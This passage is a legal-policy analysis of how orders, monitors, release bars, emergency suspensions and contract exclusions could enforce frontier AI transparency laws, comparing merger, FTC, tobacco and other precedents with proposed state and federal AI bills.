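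Merger law treats an incomplete filing much like a missing one. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered some documents in its merger filings and left others out. The same month, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.68 million because a buyer had taken control of a business before the waiting period ended. The agencies usually seek no penalty for a first, accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly.

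For most merging companies, the waiting period is a bigger threat than the daily fine. If they fail to comply substantially with the filing requirement, a court must extend the wait until they do, and a delay can cause the deal to collapse. An AI statute could similarly require a short waiting period before release that starts only when the developer files a complete transparency report. Leaving out the results of a weapons assessment would then delay the release.

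### The FTC and claims about AI

The FTC has brought several cases over claims about what AI products can do. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, of exaggerating how well they worked, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In January 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make websites accessible to people with disabilities. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised 98 percent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC said the tool was 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. In September 2025 it demanded special reports from seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, on how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

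None of these actions tested a frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk. The White House's AI policy framework anticipates a continuing role for the FTC, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, but the agency's willingness to enforce can change quickly. In December 2025 it canceled a year-old order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. After the cancellation, the government could not have sought a penalty for violating the order if Rytr repeated the conduct.

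### Orders that a frontier AI law could use

The RAISE Act's penalty clause, as reproduced by the New York State Senate, provides only for monetary penalties, as does SB 53's. A state that wants an order must seek it under a general law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. The July FRONTIER Act gives courts and the Commerce Department more direct powers.

| Order | California | New York | July FRONTIER Act | Likely speed |
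|---|---|---|---|---|
| File by a set date | Court | Court | Court | Days to months |
| Publish a correction | Court | Court | Court | Months or years |
| Accept an outside monitor | Court | Court | Automatic for very large developers; court for others | Months from a court |
| No release until filed | Court | Automatic for the disclosure statement; court for other documents | Automatic for registration; court for other documents | Immediate if automatic |
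| Suspend a model | Court | Court | Secretary of Commerce | Same day in an emergency |
| Exclude from government contracts | State purchasing officials | State purchasing officials | Not in the bill | Immediate if temporary |

California's attorney general could ask a court, under the Unfair Competition Law, to order a developer to file a missing transparency report by a set date. Intentionally disobeying that order carries a penalty of up to $6,000 a day, so ignoring it for 90 days would cost at most $540,000. New York's attorney general can seek an order on five days' notice against "repeated" illegality, which is defined to include conduct that affects more than one person. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would begin accruing before any order.

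A judge can also hold a company in contempt for defying an order and impose fines that grow quickly. In 2023 a federal judge told Twitter to hand over data from Donald Trump's account or pay $50,000 for the first day, with the amount doubling each day. Twitter complied three days late, by the court's count, and paid $350,000. On the same schedule, the example firm would owe about $205 million after 12 days, more than it gained by releasing its model early.

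The developer could contest whether its model was new enough to need a report, or whether the report it had already published was adequate. In a federal case it could also argue that the delay caused no irreparable harm. *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) held that federal agencies must normally meet the traditional test for a preliminary injunction, which includes irreparable harm, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The U.S. House text removes that requirement for emergency orders but not for missing reports. A drafter could fix this by adding a sentence that requires courts to presume irreparable harm when a required document is missing.

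A court could order corrective publication, requiring a developer to replace a false report and tell readers what was wrong with the old one. The FTC imposed a similar order on the maker of Listerine, which had advertised the mouthwash for decades as a way to prevent colds. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement that the next $10 million or so of advertising state that Listerine did not prevent colds or sore throats. The court struck out an opening phrase admitting that the earlier advertising was wrong, because the company's conduct did not justify humiliating it.

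Companies can delay these orders by arguing over the wording. A federal judge ordered the major tobacco companies to publish corrective statements in 2006, but the first ones did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017. An AI developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to publish the government's opinion of its model. That argument is weaker if the order requires only facts, such as the correct test score and the date of the test. California or New York could probably get such a correction faster by negotiating it in a settlement.

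The FRONTIER Act has a quicker procedure for redactions in outside assessments. If an official thinks a very large developer has blacked out too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. But the bill doesn't provide for what happens if the Under Secretary agrees with the official, so the Justice Department might still have to sue.

The FRONTIER Act requires outside monitoring of very large developers. Each developer's verification organization must report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary can demand another assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. A developer that refused a recommendation would get a bad opinion from the verifier, but the penalty clause doesn't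 clearly make the refusal a violation.

Under state law, a court would have to appoint the monitor, and the developer could contest the monitor's cost and scope. Apple contested both after a judge appointed a monitor for it in 2013 in a case about e-book prices. It objected to a bill of $138,432 for the first two weeks, and an appeals court made clear that the monitor could not investigate whatever he liked. AI developers could also object that giving each additional outsider access to model weights increases the risk of a leak.

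Facebook's experience shows that a monitor can also miss the problem. PwC, the accounting firm that Facebook hired for its assessments under the 2012 order, found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned about Cambridge Analytica's data in December 2015. An AI statute should let the government choose the monitor or veto the company's choice, and should require the monitor to test the underlying facts as well as conduct interviews and review policies. The White House's task force on advanced AI has already told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, as Hashim and colleagues report.

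A drafter could bar a developer from releasing a frontier model until it files a transparency report. Under SB 53, releasing a model without the report only exposes the developer to a penalty. New York's disclosure statement and the FRONTIER Act's registration are closer to such a bar, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model without them, but they contain ownership and contact details and no safety information.

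Policymakers need to decide whether a developer must only file the report or also get the government to approve it. An official with a checklist can confirm within hours that a report includes every required item, and the developer could contest little except the checklist. Approval requires experts who can judge the contents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement would bind developers only as far as the agency's capacity allows. That agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, and it would need the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

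The federal government already runs an informal approval system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, traces it to a June executive order and notes that the administration has not published the framework behind it. Outsiders can't tell which models it covers. A developer can hardly contest a refusal without seeing the standard, so a statute should at least publish the criteria and set a deadline for a decision. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer should be free to release the model unless a court orders otherwise.

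Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model after a preliminary determination, before making a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after it receives the order |
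| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order expires | 45 days after the developer receives it, or sooner |
| Final order expires | 90 days after it is issued, unless renewed on a new finding |
| Secretary rules on a request to lift the order | 14 days after the request |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If four weeks' delay costs the example firm $200 million, a 45-day suspension costs it about $320 million before a judge considers the evidence. A single federal court in Washington could then cancel the final order, but only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

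A missing report alone doesn't trigger this power. If the example firm refused to publish its weapons-test results, the Secretary would still need evidence that the model itself was dangerous, and the withheld results may be that evidence. A drafter could close this gap by letting the Secretary pause a release for a few days when a developer withholds a required test result. The pause would end as soon as the result arrived, unless the result justified an emergency order.

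The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Hashim writes that Anthropic's leaked draft, which leaves the decision to a court, would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

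The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention exclusion from government contracts as a remedy, but federal procurement rules already let agencies exclude companies that are not responsible contractors. An agency can suspend a company immediately while it investigates. A longer exclusion, called debarment, usually lasts up to three years, and the company normally has 30 days to respond after an agency proposes it. States can set similar conditions for their own purchases, and the FRONTIER Act would leave their procurement laws in place.

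EPA used this power against BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, suspending it from new federal contracts in November 2012 while existing contracts continued. EPA lifted the suspension more than 15 months later, after BP agreed to ethics and safety conditions. If the example firm expected $1 billion a year in new federal business at a 15 percent margin, a three-year exclusion would cost it about $450 million in profit.

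Exclusion is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, so a developer could challenge an exclusion that looked like punishment. It would argue that a late transparency report is weak evidence of whether it can perform a contract, although a lie about security controls clearly would matter to an agency that uses the model. Exclusion has no effect on a developer that doesn't sell to the government. Officials would also be reluctant to exclude a developer because doing so could deprive the government of the best available model.

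### Whether orders work where fines are too small

Orders can impose costs far above the states' caps. If a four-week delay costs the example firm $200 million, each day costs about $7.1 million, roughly seven times the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum. A delay of three and a half hours costs more than California's maximum for one violation. The cost rises with the value of the model, and no court has to estimate the firm's gain. A judge can also issue an injunction without a jury.

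Requiring a report before release works very well against missing reports but does little against false ones. Suppose again that an honest report would force the example firm to delay its release by four weeks. Because the firm could no longer release the model without publishing a report, it would have to accept the delay or lie, and a convincing lie would let it release on time. The requirement therefore makes a serious penalty for false reports more necessary.

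An order can also come too late, since one issued six months after a release can't undo the early sales. To stop the example firm in time, the state would have to learn of the skipped evaluation before launch and persuade a judge within days, probably over the objections of the firm's own experts. The federal bills propose dedicated officials for frontier AI, but a state attorney general's office may have only a few people who can read a model evaluation critically.

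Relying on orders alone also leaves every company's first violation unpunished. If the only consequence of the example firm's first false report is an order not to publish another, the firm keeps the whole $200 million. The order does make the next violation easier to deter. If a monitor raises the chance of a fine for a second false report from 25 percent to 80 percent, the fine needed to deter it falls from $800 million to $250 million, which is still far above any state's cap.

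A statute could provide for both orders and fines, and waive the fine for a first violation only when the company made an honest mistake and corrected it promptly, as the merger agencies do.

A mistaken order can cost a developer far more than a mistaken fine. If a court wrongly fines the example firm $1 million and the firm wins on appeal, it gets the money back. If an official wrongly suspends its model for four weeks, nobody returns the $200 million it loses, because governments generally don't have to post the bond that a private party must provide when it seeks an injunction. A suspension also harms customers, such as hospitals or banks, that already depend on the model. An official could use the threat of suspension to extract concessions unrelated to safety, and a developer planning to launch the following week would probably agree to them. Short time limits, written reasons and a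 quick hearing reduce these risks. The FRONTIER Act has all three, but its 45-day limit on provisional orders is long when a four-week suspension can cost a developer $200 million. Having a judge review the evidence within the first week or two would protect developers better, and it would hinder the government little if the danger were real.
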